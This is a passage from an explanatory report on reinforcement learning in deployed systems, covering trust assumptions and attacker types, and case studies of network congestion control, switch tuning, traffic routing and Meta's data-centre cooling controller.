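# Reinforcement learning in live networks, resource allocation, login checks and trading: what these systems trust and where that exposes them

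## What does a reinforcement learning system do, and what must it take on trust?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which software learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results, without being told the correct action. The method became famous through board games and video games, but companies also use it to set sending rates on networks, cool data centres, match drivers to riders, respond to failed logins and execute trades. Unlike in a game, much of what the software measures in these settings, and some of what it learns from, comes from customers, competitors and strangers, which matters for security.

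### The loop

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At each step the controller reads whether the battery is high or low and picks an action: search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or, if the battery is low, return to the charger. It then receives a score and a new battery level from its environment. Each can scores +1, a flat battery that forces someone to rescue the robot scores −3, and a trip to the charger scores 0.

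What the system measures at each step is the observation, the score is the reward, and the rule that turns an observation into an action is the policy. For the robot a policy could be a table with two rows. Elsewhere it is often a large neural network, and it may give probabilities for several actions instead of naming one. Training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward over time, and "over time" has an exact meaning. The quantity to maximise is the expected discounted return:

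Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state s under a policy π is the return to expect from s onwards if the system keeps following π:

v_π(s) = E_π[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

Suppose a search yields two cans and has an even chance of running a high battery down to low, a wait yields one can, and γ is 0.9. When the battery is low, waiting gives an immediate reward of 1 and recharging gives 0. Starting from a low battery, a robot that always waits collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. A robot that recharges whenever the battery is low and searches whenever it is high has a value of about 12.4 from the same start, because recharging lets it search again. If γ were 0, only the next reward would count, so waiting would be better than recharging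 when the battery is low.

The discount rate, γ, therefore determines how far into the future rewards carry much weight in training. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that a rate of 1 − 1/T corresponds to a horizon of about T steps. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, a γ of 0.95 means a horizon of about two seconds.

In RL, the action changes the next observation, and the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. A spam filter or an image classifier instead learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and its classification of one item does not affect which item comes next. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, treats trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two features that distinguish RL.

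Both features affect what happens when an input is wrong. A bad action leaves the system in a worse position for the next decision, so one false observation can cost more than one step. A false reward spreads too, through the way many RL methods learn values. After each step they apply an update of this form:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The update moves the estimate for the state just left, s, a fraction η (the step size) of the way towards the reward r plus the discounted estimate for the state just reached, s′. If η is 0.1 and someone inflates one reward by 10, the estimate for s ends up 1 too high. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next time an earlier state leads into s, that state's estimate becomes 0.09 too high, even though nobody altered the reward there.

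### Simulators, logs and live service

An RL system can get its experience from a simulator, from stored records or from the live service.

A reinforcement learning system can learn most easily in a simulator, where data are practically unlimited and mistakes harm nobody, but many operators lack a usable one. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), of Google and DeepMind, wrote in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that real systems rarely come with a good simulator, and gave data-centre cooling plants as an example of a system too complex to model properly.

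Offline RL trains on stored records instead. An operator replacing an existing controller usually has logs of what that controller observed, what it did and what happened next. The operator trains a first policy on these logs, a second on the logs the first policy produces, and so on. No one has to experiment on the live system during training, but the logs cover only what earlier controllers tried. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that the logs will also contain very few safety violations to learn from.

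The operator also has to judge the new policy before running it. A common method is to reweight the log. If the old controller chose an action in 10% of similar cases and the new policy would choose it in 50%, each logged instance of that action counts five times. Over a sequence of decisions these factors multiply, so a few records can receive most of the weight. The method works only if the log includes the old controller's probabilities, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists recording them among the characteristics of a production system.

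Online learning updates the policy, or its value estimates, from live results. The data are fully realistic, but the system has to perform acceptably while it learns. It may also learn slowly. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention control steps lasting from an hour to several months.

Operators often combine the methods. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes practice as a cycle of online learning during a deployment, offline analysis afterwards, and a redesign of the system for the next deployment. "Trained in a simulator" or "trained on logs" may therefore describe only one stage in a system's life.

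A system that learns in live use must also explore. If it always takes the action with the best estimate, it may never discover a better one, so it must sometimes try actions that look worse. The simplest method, ε-greedy, picks an action at random with a small probability ε. With two actions and ε at 0.1, the worse-looking action gets 5% of cases, whether the two estimates are 1 and 9 or 4.9 and 5.1. Boltzmann exploration chooses the worse-looking action less often as the gap between the estimates grows. In Murphy's comparison of the two methods, that action gets 45% of cases when the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, 12% when they are 4 and 6, and almost none when they are 1 and 9. Exploring in a simulator harms no one, but in live use some customers get the worse-looking action.

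Many commercial systems need only a contextual bandit, a simpler form of reinforcement learning that takes one case, picks one action, collects one reward and ignores any effect on later cases. In online advertising, the usual example, the context is the page a visitor is reading, the action is the choice of advertisement, and the reward is a click. Bandits are much easier to train and check than full reinforcement learning systems. But they assume that the next case will arrive regardless of what the system just did, which is false when an irritating advertisement makes a visitor leave.

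### Four things the system cannot check for itself

None of these methods tests whether its own inputs are trustworthy. A trust assumption is something a system takes as true about its inputs without checking. Four such assumptions recur across the deployments in the following sections, and each raises the question of who outside the operator can influence the input.

The first thing a reinforcement learning system must trust is that its observations are truthful. RL theory allows for incomplete and noisy observations. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues consider almost all real systems partially observable, and their examples include wear on a motor, build-up in a pipe and a user's mental state. The usual remedy is to give the policy a history of recent observations instead of only the latest. But the standard model draws each observation at random from a distribution that depends on the true state,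 and it does not account for a person who selects the reading to provoke a particular action. *Introduction* treats the state signal as the output of some preprocessing system and leaves its construction aside, which is reasonable in a textbook on decision-making. In a deployment, someone has to ask where each measurement comes from and who else can affect it.

The assumption about rewards has two parts. The first is that the reward measures what the operator wants, and this can be false even if no outsider interferes. Sutton and Barto say that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished", and warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and so might learn to touch it repeatedly.

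The other assumption is that nobody falsifies or steers the reward. The textbook places the reward calculation outside the learner so that the learner cannot rewrite it, but this does not stop third parties from manipulating the reward. If an office worker hoarded cans and handed them over only beside the coffee machine, the robot would learn to wait there, even though every can in the log was genuine. So it matters who produces the event that the operator counts as success, such as a click, a completed ride or a delivered packet.

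A reinforcement learning system also relies on its training environment resembling the live one. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) treats the gap between the two as a pervasive problem, found in robotics, transport and recommender systems, where users' tastes keep changing. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), which draws on an actual installation, includes dependence on simulated dynamics among the difficulties that arose. Training on logs also leaves a gap, because logs describe the period in which the operator collected them. Outsiders can widen either gap, since some supply the behaviour that fills the log or calibrates the simulator, and others can behave in ways the training never included once the system is live.

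The last assumption is that other parties do not adapt to the system. Most RL methods treat the environment as fixed while the policy improves. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and colleagues (2022) instead let both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states depend on the deployed policy. They give the example of self-driving cars, which may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave and so make their designers' assumptions about traffic outdated.

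When a policy changes its environment, the natural response is to retrain it on fresh data until it stops changing. The resulting policy suits the environment it has created, but another policy might have created a better environment. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier work in the area, all of which found the stable policy but missed the best one. People can adapt to a policy without malice, as drivers do when they learn when a platform pays more, or traders when they learn how a rival splits its orders. Both are responding to incentives.

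### Kinds of attacker

Poor design and ordinary adaptation can break all four assumptions without an attack, so it helps to distinguish safety from security. *The Faults in Our π∗s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) illustrates the difference with a driving example. Safe RL tries to ensure that a car does not learn to collide with things. Security concerns a person who wants a collision and might cause one by tampering with the sensor input, even if the policy is provably safe on untampered input.

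Security researchers classify attackers first by when they act. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates attacks during training from attacks on a deployed system. In a training-time attack, called poisoning, the attacker controls some of the training data, the model's parameters or the code. After deployment, the attacker changes the model's inputs or queries it to extract information. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. It usually requires both kinds of attack, because someone must plant the behaviour during training and later show the model the signal.

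RL gives attackers more places to interfere. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. For commercial services, the important distinction is between observations and the environment. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses separate notation for the two and also records whether the attacker operates an agent inside the environment.

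To alter an observation, an attacker has to interfere with the information that reaches the policy, for instance by forging a sensor reading. Altering the environment may only require acting in it. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an attacker who cannot touch the victim's system or anyone else's agents. The attacker can only release an additional agent into an open environment, and that agent does not take part in the victim's task.

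Combining timing with access gives four positions:

| | Can alter data inside the system | Can only take part, as a customer, sender or trader |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Edits the log, the reward records or the training code | Behaves so that an accurate log teaches the wrong lesson |
| During use | Forges a measurement before it reaches the policy | Creates real conditions that the policy measures correctly and handles badly |

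The columns call for different defences. Access controls, signed messages and audits make it harder to alter data inside a system. They do little against a participant, whose clicks, packets and orders are authentic. There are also far more participants than people who can alter data inside the system, because the service exists to admit participants. Cost usually limits what they can do, since orders need capital and traffic needs bandwidth.

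The rows overlap. A system that learns online trains while in use, so one manipulation can both distort the current decision and shift later ones. If the policy is frozen between scheduled updates, the manipulation affects only the current decision, at least until the logs from that period are used in the next round of training.

### Three grades of deployment

How much this matters depends on whether a system has real users, so this report sorts systems into three grades. A system is in production if it routinely serves real users. It is in a field trial if its operator tested it for a time on a live service. It is laboratory-only if its tests took place only in simulation or on a test network. For robotics, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024) sorts published work on a finer scale of six levels, from validation in simulation alone to deployment in a commercial product. Its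 grading has to rely on the experiments that researchers chose to report, and many papers described a single real-world trial.

Most published work belongs in the lowest grade. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that most RL studies on connected devices rely on simulation and never reached physical equipment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* finds that many papers labelled "real-world" report only results from a simulator or a backtest, which is a replay of historical data. Few cases meet that survey's stricter standard for production, which calls for documents that establish what the learner controlled, how it reached production, what guardrails and fallbacks surrounded it, and how the operator measured its effect.

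Some cases are borderline. The energy controller in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* ran real equipment, but in a research factory built for such tests, so it counts as laboratory only. Even a system that is clearly in production can involve less RL than that label suggests. In Meta's advertising bidding system, which the economics survey describes, neural networks are used only in training, to tune the settings of an existing controller, and only the controller goes live. An outsider therefore cannot feed misleading input to the networks in live use, but may still be able to reach the data used to tune the controller.

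Evidence of attack needs a separate grade, either "reported attack" or "inferred exposure". A reported attack is one that someone documented on a running service. An exposure is inferred when the system's design relies on an input that outsiders can influence, but nobody has publicly shown that anyone did.

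## How does reinforcement learning steer network traffic, and does it choose routes?

Every network needs rules for how fast each computer sends data, when switches signal senders to slow down, and which path the data takes. Engineers handle these separately, as congestion control, switch tuning and traffic engineering. Microsoft uses an RL policy for congestion control in Teams calls, and Huawei engineers have used one to tune switches in working data centres. According to the public record, networks mostly choose routes with conventional optimisation, and RL for routing is still being tested.

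### How congestion control works

Data travels in packets. When packets reach a switch faster than it can forward them, they wait in a queue, and if the queue fills up, the switch discards some. The sender cannot measure the queue directly. It has to choose a sending rate based on slower replies, missing packets, or congestion marks that switches set in packet headers, while an unknown number of other senders do the same on the same link.

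The classic congestion-control rule is to raise a sender's rate by a fixed amount at each step until the first sign of congestion, then halve it. This moves competing senders towards equal shares. Suppose two of them transmit at 60 and 20 megabits per second. Halving takes them to 30 and 10, which cuts the gap from 40 to 20, and adding the same amount to both leaves the gap at 20. After a few rounds the rates are nearly equal. If both senders instead multiplied their rates by the same factors on the way up as well as down, the faster one would stay three times as fast.

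Newer rules refine this one and have more constants to set. *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* (Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues, 2022) notes that experts have to calibrate these constants by hand and often still get poor results. DCQCN, a common rule in data centres, works well with steady traffic but adapts slowly when traffic changes. RL can be used to learn the rule instead. It suits the problem because each rate affects what the sender measures next and the penalty for sending too fast arrives late.

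Much of this work on general internet traffic is experimental. In 2019 Facebook researchers built mvfst-rl on the company's software for QUIC, a protocol that carries much web traffic. Earlier RL set-ups borrowed their structure from games and made the sender wait while the policy computed its next action, which wastes capacity on a real link. With mvfst-rl the sender keeps transmitting, and the policy trains with actions that take effect after a delay. The researchers tested it only in the laboratory, on emulated networks.

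*Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (2025) reports large-scale experiments with three later policies that are public: Orca, Sage and Astraea. Sage learns from recorded traces of many existing algorithms before it runs inside the Linux operating system. A recurring concern in the study is that a learned policy's behavior is hard to reason about, which is less of a problem with a rule that fits on a page.

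### The Teams bandwidth estimator

In a video call, the receiving computer estimates the connection's available bandwidth and reports it to the sender, which adjusts its audio and video to fit. An estimate that is too high overloads the link, causing frozen video and garbled speech, while one that is too low makes the picture worse than the link could carry. *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation* (Khairy, Mittag and colleagues, 2026) describes the reinforcement learning estimator that Microsoft has in production in Teams, where it serves millions of people a day.

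The estimator runs every 60 milliseconds. Its observation consists of nine measurements: the rate at which data arrives, the delay, the share of packets lost, the jitter (how unevenly packets arrive), the proportions of video, audio, screen-sharing and probe packets, and the latest bandwidth figure from the probes. It receives each measurement for three 60-millisecond windows and three 600-millisecond windows, 54 numbers in all. Its action is one number, the available bandwidth in bits per second. It has no direct measurement of the link's capacity or competing traffic, only of their effects on the packets.

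The reward is a weighted average of two quality scores:

r = α × audio quality + (1 − α) × video quality

The weight α is between 0 and 1. If it were 0.5, a moment with audio at 4.4 and video at 4.0 on a five-point scale would score 4.2.

People can't rate a call every 60 milliseconds, so software has to predict both scores. For audio, Microsoft ran calls through equipment that imitates bad networks, had people rate the recordings from 1 to 5, and trained a model to predict those ratings. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ratings. But it needs the raw sound, which would violate users' privacy, and too much computation to run during a call. So Microsoft trained a smaller model to reproduce the large model's scores from technical figures such as receiving rate and jitter. It built the video score in much the same way, from figures such as resolution, freezes and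 frame rate. The reward is therefore one model's estimate of another model's estimate of human ratings.

Microsoft collected about one million traces from real Teams calls as training data. An older, rule-based estimator had estimated the bandwidth in those calls using an unscented Kalman filter, a standard technique for inferring a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. Each trace contains the estimator's measurements, its bandwidth estimates and the predicted call quality that followed.

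Microsoft chose offline RL because a policy that experiments on live calls would spoil some of them. The method learns two quantities from the logged estimates. Q(s, a) is the long-run quality to expect after giving estimate a in situation s, and V(s) is a benchmark close to the quality that the better logged estimates achieve in that situation. The difference, A = Q − V, is positive when an estimate beats the benchmark. The policy then learns to imitate the logged estimates, each weighted in proportion to exp(βA), where β is a positive constant. With β at 1, an estimate that beats the benchmark by one point gets a weight of 2.7, and one that falls short by a point gets 0.37. This moves the policy towards the old estimator's best decisions, but training does little to push it towards estimates that the log never contained.

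Khairy and colleagues refine the standard version of this method by representing Q and V as probability distributions rather than single numbers. They do this because the same packet statistics can come from quite different networks, so the same estimate can turn out well or badly.

After a staged rollout, Microsoft compared the new estimator with the old one for two weeks on more than 25 million randomly assigned calls. Among the calls that users rated, the share with a poor rating fell from 1.80% to 1.60%, a relative drop of about 11%. The predicted scores hardly changed, going from 4.4701 to 4.4702 for audio and from 4.1700 to 4.1721 for video.

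This result is slightly odd, since training maximised the predicted scores but the users' own ratings improved. The explanation may be that most calls run on good connections, where there is nothing to gain, and the benefit falls on a few bad ones. Microsoft's tests on an emulated network fit this. On a steady four-megabit link the new estimator's reward was within 0.01 of the old one's, but on a link with random packet loss it rose from 2.63 to 2.98. The improvement in ratings is less certain than it would be if all 25 million calls had been rated, because only rated calls count towards it. If the two estimators were equally good, chance would still produce a gap this large about once in 45 such tests.

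### Would a simpler predictor do?

Song and Meo, in *Debunking Reinforcement Learning for Bandwidth Estimation in Real-Time Communications* (2025), think RL is the wrong tool for estimating bandwidth. They argue that knowing the available bandwidth accurately leads to a good call, and that predicting it is ordinary regression, in which a model learns from examples with correct answers. In their view, a reward that mixes several aims only makes the target less clear.

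The first test compared an RL model with Prophet, an ideal estimator that knows the true bandwidth in advance and reports about 90% of it to leave a margin. The RL model had a large advantage because it had trained on the same five network traces used in the test. It did clearly better than Prophet on one trace, which had unusually low and stable bandwidth, and about the same on the other four.

No real estimator has the information Prophet uses, so Song and Meo trained a small neural network to approximate Prophet. In the first stage, the network learned from sessions that Prophet controlled. In the second, its own estimates controlled the session so that it could learn to recover from its errors, since in use each error changes the packets that arrive next. Both stages used the true bandwidth as the correct answer.

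This regressor averaged 83.9 out of 100 on 163 traces from real networks, replayed in an emulator. The best RL model scored 81.2, and three others that had won prizes in a competition run by Microsoft's researchers scored between 77.3 and 80.5. Google's hand-written rule scored 68.2. The regressor trained in about half an hour, while the RL models took six hours or more.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the three prize-winners, because they had trained to improve predicted audio and video quality, whereas Song and Meo's score averages link use, delay and packet loss. Song and Meo partly addressed this by retraining the three on Prophet's sessions with a reward made of network measurements. The best of them then reached 82.9, still a little short.

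A more serious limitation is that Song and Meo's method needs the true bandwidth at every moment of training. An emulator can provide this, but a live call between two homes can't, so Microsoft's logs contain quality scores but not the true bandwidth. Song and Meo also did not test the estimator that Microsoft deployed, and they leave live use to future work. Their results are a good reason not to use RL by default, but it is still unknown whether Teams would do better without it.

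### ACC: tuning the switches

The Teams estimator works at the ends of a connection. Inside a data centre, switches can also warn senders before queues overflow, using explicit congestion notification (ECN). A switch marks packets once its queue passes a threshold, the receiver passes the warning back, and the sender slows down. The operator sets a low threshold, a high threshold and a maximum marking rate. The switch marks no packets below the low threshold and all of them above the high one. Between the two, the share it marks rises with the queue, up to the maximum.

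Good settings depend on the traffic. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ACC*, found that a threshold of 500 kilobytes worked best when eight servers each sent 32 streams to one receiver, but 50 kilobytes worked best when 15 servers each sent eight. A low threshold keeps queues short, which helps small urgent messages but slows large transfers. Operators could spend weeks or months tuning these settings, and the traffic would still change between day and night.

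ACC, which Yan and colleagues developed at Huawei and Nanjing University, puts an RL policy in each switch. For every queue, the policy receives the queue length, the rate of outgoing data, the rate of marked packets and the ECN settings from the last three intervals. It then picks new settings from a short list. The low threshold, for example, starts at 20 kilobytes and can double repeatedly up to about ten megabytes. Each interval lasts about ten network round trips, so senders have time to react to one setting before the next arrives.

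The reward is a weighted sum of link use and a score for short queues. The operator chooses the weights, and Yan and colleagues recommend 0.7 and 0.3 for storage systems. The queue score starts at 1 and drops by 0.1 for each step of the doubling scale that the queue exceeds. A link at 90% of capacity with a 70-kilobyte queue gives a reward of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87. A full link with a 640-kilobyte queue gives only 0.85, so with these weights using the last tenth of capacity does not make up for the longer queue.

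Yan and colleagues rejected using a single controller for the whole network. They calculated that collecting measurements from 1,000 switches every 100 microseconds would take 476 gigabits per second of bandwidth, and a central decision would arrive milliseconds late in a network that needs one within microseconds.

ACC first trains offline on artificial bursts of traffic and on traces of storage, supercomputing and machine-learning jobs. Each switch then keeps learning online from live traffic, exploring less over time. Every few seconds the switches also exchange samples of their experience through a shared memory, so one switch can learn from conditions that have occurred only at another.

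By 2021 ACC had run for a year in production data centres that supported financial applications and cloud storage, one of them with about 300 machines. Storage operations per second rose by about 20% over the equipment maker's fixed settings. This is weaker evidence than the Teams test because it compares performance before and after the change, without random assignment. Yan and colleagues also tested a version of ACC without offline training by switching the traffic abruptly from one pattern to another. Transfers slowed for about a second, after which ACC did better than the fixed settings.

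Huawei sells a function called AI ECN, which may well have come from ACC. According to Huawei's *What Is AI ECN?*, updated in February 2024, a neural network sets the thresholds for kinds of traffic it was trained on, and a search procedure gradually corrects them for other kinds. The inputs are much like ACC's, but the description mentions neither ACC nor reinforcement learning. An earlier Huawei post, *What is happening in the field of conditional lossless networks*, says that AI ECN sets its thresholds using double deep Q-learning, the RL method that ACC uses, and that a second neural network judges whether a recommended threshold is reliable. RL therefore very probably did reach the product, but it is unclear from Huawei's descriptions whether customers' switches still learn from live traffic, as ACC's did.

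Another vendor, H3C, offers a function of the same name. According to H3C's *18-AIOps Configuration Guide*, the function is off by default, needs a licence, and sets thresholds either with a neural network or by moving them in fixed steps. The guide does not mention RL, and a neural network can learn such a task without it. Thresholds can also be adjusted without learning. *Coupling ECN Marking Thresholds with Dynamic Buffer Allocation*, by Yang, Cheng and colleagues, proposes a fixed rule that ties the threshold to the amount of memory a switch currently allows the queue.

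### RL-CC: a policy inside the network card

RL-CC, short for reinforcement learning congestion control, is NVIDIA's attempt to set sending rates fast enough for data centres. A round trip there takes about ten microseconds, and Fuhrer and colleagues allowed the policy two microseconds per decision. The policy runs in the sender's network card and controls one stream of data. Its inputs are the stream's rate, its own past decisions and the round-trip time of its probes, with no information about other streams.

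Each action multiplies the rate, for instance by 1.1 or 0.9. As the example of the two senders showed, multiplying in both directions tends to preserve an unfair split. In RL-CC the fairness comes from the reward:

r = −(target − max(I − β, 0) × √rate)²

Here, I is the round-trip time divided by its value on an empty network, β is an amount of delay to tolerate, and target is a constant that the operator chooses. The reward reaches its maximum, zero, when the product on the right equals the target. Streams that share a bottleneck have about the same delay, so their rewards can all reach zero only if they send at the same rate. If a stream sends faster than the others, its product is too large, and training pushes its rate down.

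The formula also predicts queue length. If N streams share the link equally and rates are fractions of the full link speed, I settles at β + target × √N. Fuhrer and colleagues set β to 1.5 and the target to 0.064, so the predicted round trip is about 2.0 times the minimum for 64 streams and 4.4 times for 2,048. In their simulations, latency rose from 12 to 27 microseconds between those two cases, close to the predicted ratio.

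Researchers trained the policy in a simulation with a single switch. The resulting neural network was tiny by present standards, with 2,753 parameters, but it still did not fit on the network card, which has only a few hundred bytes of memory for the policy and cannot do floating-point arithmetic. A cut-down version needed 450 microseconds per decision, and a simpler design needed 17.

Fuhrer and colleagues made the trained policy faster through distillation, which means training one model to copy another. They recorded what the policy did in many situations and fitted decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests, to its outputs. Up to ten trees, each no more than four tests deep, reach a decision in 0.9 microseconds. This speed mattered in tests with 64 streams on real network cards, where the trees delivered 86% of the link's capacity, while the two slower versions delivered about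 a third and lost thousands of packets.

On a cluster of 64 machines, RL-CC had lower latency than DCQCN and lost far fewer packets, although DCQCN moved slightly more data when many machines sent to one. RL-CC also did better overall than Swift, a rule that relies on delay, but NVIDIA had to write its own version of Swift for the comparison. The traffic came from benchmark programs and the main tests lasted a minute, so RL-CC had been tested only in laboratory conditions at that point, although Fuhrer and colleagues call the cluster live.

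RL-CC's present status is unknown. NVIDIA's *The Data Center’s Traffic Cop* said that the team wanted to present the work in a form ready for immediate adoption. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes the network that NVIDIA now supplies to clusters with more than a million graphics processors in total. Its senders also measure round-trip times with probes, combine these with ECN marks, and adjust their rates towards a changing round-trip target. The paper leaves out the exact rules for updating the rate, and its account of congestion control does not mention RL. The description would fit either a descendant of RL-CC or a rule that an engineer wrote by hand.

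### Choosing routes

Spectrum-X also shows how a large production network picks paths with a simple method. For each packet, the switch compares the queues at the possible exits and sends the packet to one of the shortest. If a link fails elsewhere in the network, slower software works out how much capacity remains in each direction and gives the switches new weights.

There is little time for anything more elaborate. Khashab and colleagues found that when the choice of exit lagged one microsecond behind the state of the queues, the queues were almost five times as long as with a lag of 100 nanoseconds. At 2.5 microseconds, the choices were practically random. RL-CC's fast version, which uses decision trees, needs 0.9 microseconds on a network card.

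Between data centres the timescale is minutes, and there an operator can afford to compute a plan. It estimates how much traffic each pair of sites wants to exchange, lists the paths that could carry it, and solves an optimisation problem:

maximise the sum of all flows xₚ, where p is a path, so that
– the flows for each pair of sites add up to no more than that pair's demand, and
– the flows across each link add up to no more than its capacity.

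Suppose two traffic demands of 8 units each have the same direct link as their shortest route. The link has a capacity of 10, and one of the demands could also use a detour with room for 6. Sending everything over the direct link delivers 10 units, while the optimal plan puts 6 units on the detour and delivers all 16. Google's B4 and Microsoft's SWAN, the best-known published networks of this kind, solve such problems with linear programming or fast approximations to it. These methods long predate deep learning and can guarantee that a plan stays within every capacity in the model.

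The calculation takes longer as the network grows. Teal, which Xu, Yan and colleagues presented in 2023, uses RL to shorten it. A neural network first summarises the links, paths and demands, and an RL policy then splits each demand among its available paths. The policy handles each demand separately to keep the task manageable. However, the reward measures the result for the whole network, so a split that crowds out other traffic scores badly. The resulting plan may still overload some links, so Teal then runs a few rounds of a conventional optimisation method to reduce the excess.

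On a network of more than 1,700 sites, with traffic data from Microsoft, Teal came close to the optimal plan and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the commercial solver. It satisfied 6% to 32% more demand than other methods for speeding up the calculation. These tests used recorded traffic, so Teal is laboratory only. Its use of RL is also modest, because one plan has little effect on the demands that arrive in the next period. That makes the problem closer to a contextual bandit than to driving a car. This work does not show RL controlling routes in a production network, where its most plausible role is to find a good first answer to a conventional problem more quickly.

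### Mobile networks

A mobile base station makes similar choices over a radio link: which phone transmits when, how to divide capacity between services, and how much error protection to add when a signal is weak. Each choice affects the backlog at the next one, so researchers have often tried RL here. Open RAN, a set of standards, lets operators add other companies' control software, including RL policies, to a radio network. In the ColO-RAN project, researchers at Northeastern University used it to test RL policies for dividing capacity and scheduling transmissions on an emulated network with seven base stations and 42 users.

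That is laboratory work, and it is hard to establish whether commercial networks used RL for radio control in 2025 and 2026. Equipment makers advertise AI features for this purpose, but as with AI ECN, a product can use a neural network without using RL. Such a product is evidence of RL in production only if an operator or vendor names the method and describes what it controlled on a live network.

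### Who can influence these systems?

None of the works above reports an attack. The exposures in this table are inferences from the designs.

| | Observations | Rewards | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams estimator | Anyone who shares the link, the other caller's device, network providers | A modified app could record false quality figures | Callers, each with a tiny share of the log |
| ACC | Anyone who sends through the switch | The same senders | The same senders, while the switch learns online |
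| RL-CC | Anyone who shares the path, and the receiver | Only the operator of the simulator | Only the operator of the simulator |
| Teal | Customers, through the traffic they generate | Only the operator, who computes them | Customers, through recorded traffic |

Khairy and colleagues list competing traffic among the things that affect what the Teams estimator measures. If a neighbour on a shared connection starts a large download, the estimate falls, as it should. A deliberate burst of traffic would have the same effect, on the old rule-based estimator as much as on the new one. RL adds uncertainty about how the estimator will respond to patterns that weren't in the logs.

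The Teams training data are harder to influence. Someone who managed to plant 1,000 false traces would control about 0.1% of the log. False user ratings would not enter the reward, though they could affect Microsoft's decision about which estimator to keep. Because estimators are assigned at random, dishonest ratings would affect both about equally, unless the raters could tell which one they had.

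ACC looks the most exposed of the four. A sender's traffic determines the queue length and link use that the policy observes, and the same two figures make up the reward from which the switch learns. Because switches share experience, unusual traffic at one could also affect settings at others. The reward does not depend on whose data fills the link, so it can be high even when one tenant crowds out the others. This matters little where one company owns all the servers, but it matters more in a public cloud, where strangers rent neighbouring machines.

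With RL-CC, an outsider can affect only the measurements. A slow receiver can slow a sender down, and this is intentional in Spectrum-X. Khashab and colleagues explain that a slow receiver lengthens the round trip, so the sender backs off before the queue spreads to other traffic.

When Fuhrer and colleagues fed artificial inputs to RL-CC, it cut the rate by 11% if an under-used link suddenly became congested, but by only 6% if the congestion continued. It raised the rate by 15% once congestion gave way to spare capacity. One burst of attack traffic followed by a lull would therefore leave the victim's rate roughly where it started, since 0.89 × 1.15 is about 1.02. So repeated bursts might do no more damage than a steady load, even though sudden congestion triggers the larger cut.

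## How does it allocate cooling, computing capacity and rides?

Anyone who can send packets through a network can affect what its controllers measure. Outsiders have much less influence on a data centre's cooling system, because its readings come from the operator's own sensors. In ride-hailing, drivers and riders produce almost everything the matching system observes and learns from. RL is in production for both cooling and ride matching. Researchers have tried it in cloud computing for more than a decade, but it seems to have had little practical use there.

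### Meta's airflow controller

Most of Meta's older data centres cool their servers with outside air. If the air is too cold, the building mixes in warm exhaust from the servers, and if it is too hot or dry, a misting chamber adds water. Fans then push the air into "cold aisles" in front of the server racks, and the heated air leaves through "hot aisles". The air must stay between 18 and 30°C, and its relative humidity between 13% and 80%.

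The operator has to supply enough air to keep the servers from overheating without wasting fan power and, in hot or dry weather, water. Normally the building management system, the software that runs the plant, calculates a target airflow from a few inputs, such as server load and cold-aisle temperature. The formula is simple and poorly captures how conditions in different parts of the building affect each other.

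Meta replaced the formula with an RL policy. Its observation covers the outside air, the supply air, the hot and cold aisles, and the servers' power use. Its action is the airflow target, or setpoint, which determines fan speed. The reward measures how efficiently the building uses energy or water, though Meta gives no exact formula for it. Separate control loops still handle temperature and humidity.

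The policy trained in a simulator, because a bad decision in a live building could overheat the servers. The simulator is a set of differential equations that describe the building's shape, materials and equipment. It calculates energy use, cold-aisle temperature and air pressure from the weather, the server load and a schedule of setpoints. Each round of training starts from conditions that Meta's sensors recorded. The learner tries various airflow settings, and the simulator calculates the next conditions and the reward for each. The settings with the best rewards become examples for the policy to learn from.

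A simulator can also produce conditions that no log contains, such as extreme weather, and represent a new building with no history. But the policy inherits any errors in the simulator.

In 2021 Meta began a pilot in one data-centre region, with the policy setting the airflow directly. Over the next couple of years it cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% on average and water use by 4%, and temperatures stayed within their limits. Fan energy can fall more than water use because a fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so running it 7% slower saves about 20% of its power. Water is saved only when the air needs misting.

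In August 2026 Meta said that it had extended the approach to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet, so the approach is in production. Meta repeated the pilot's savings in the announcement but gave no figure for the whole fleet. Most of the company's newest AI data centres use liquid cooling, pumping a mixture of water and glycol past the chips in a closed loop. Meta does not say that RL controls those loops.

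### A policy trained on a data centre's own logs

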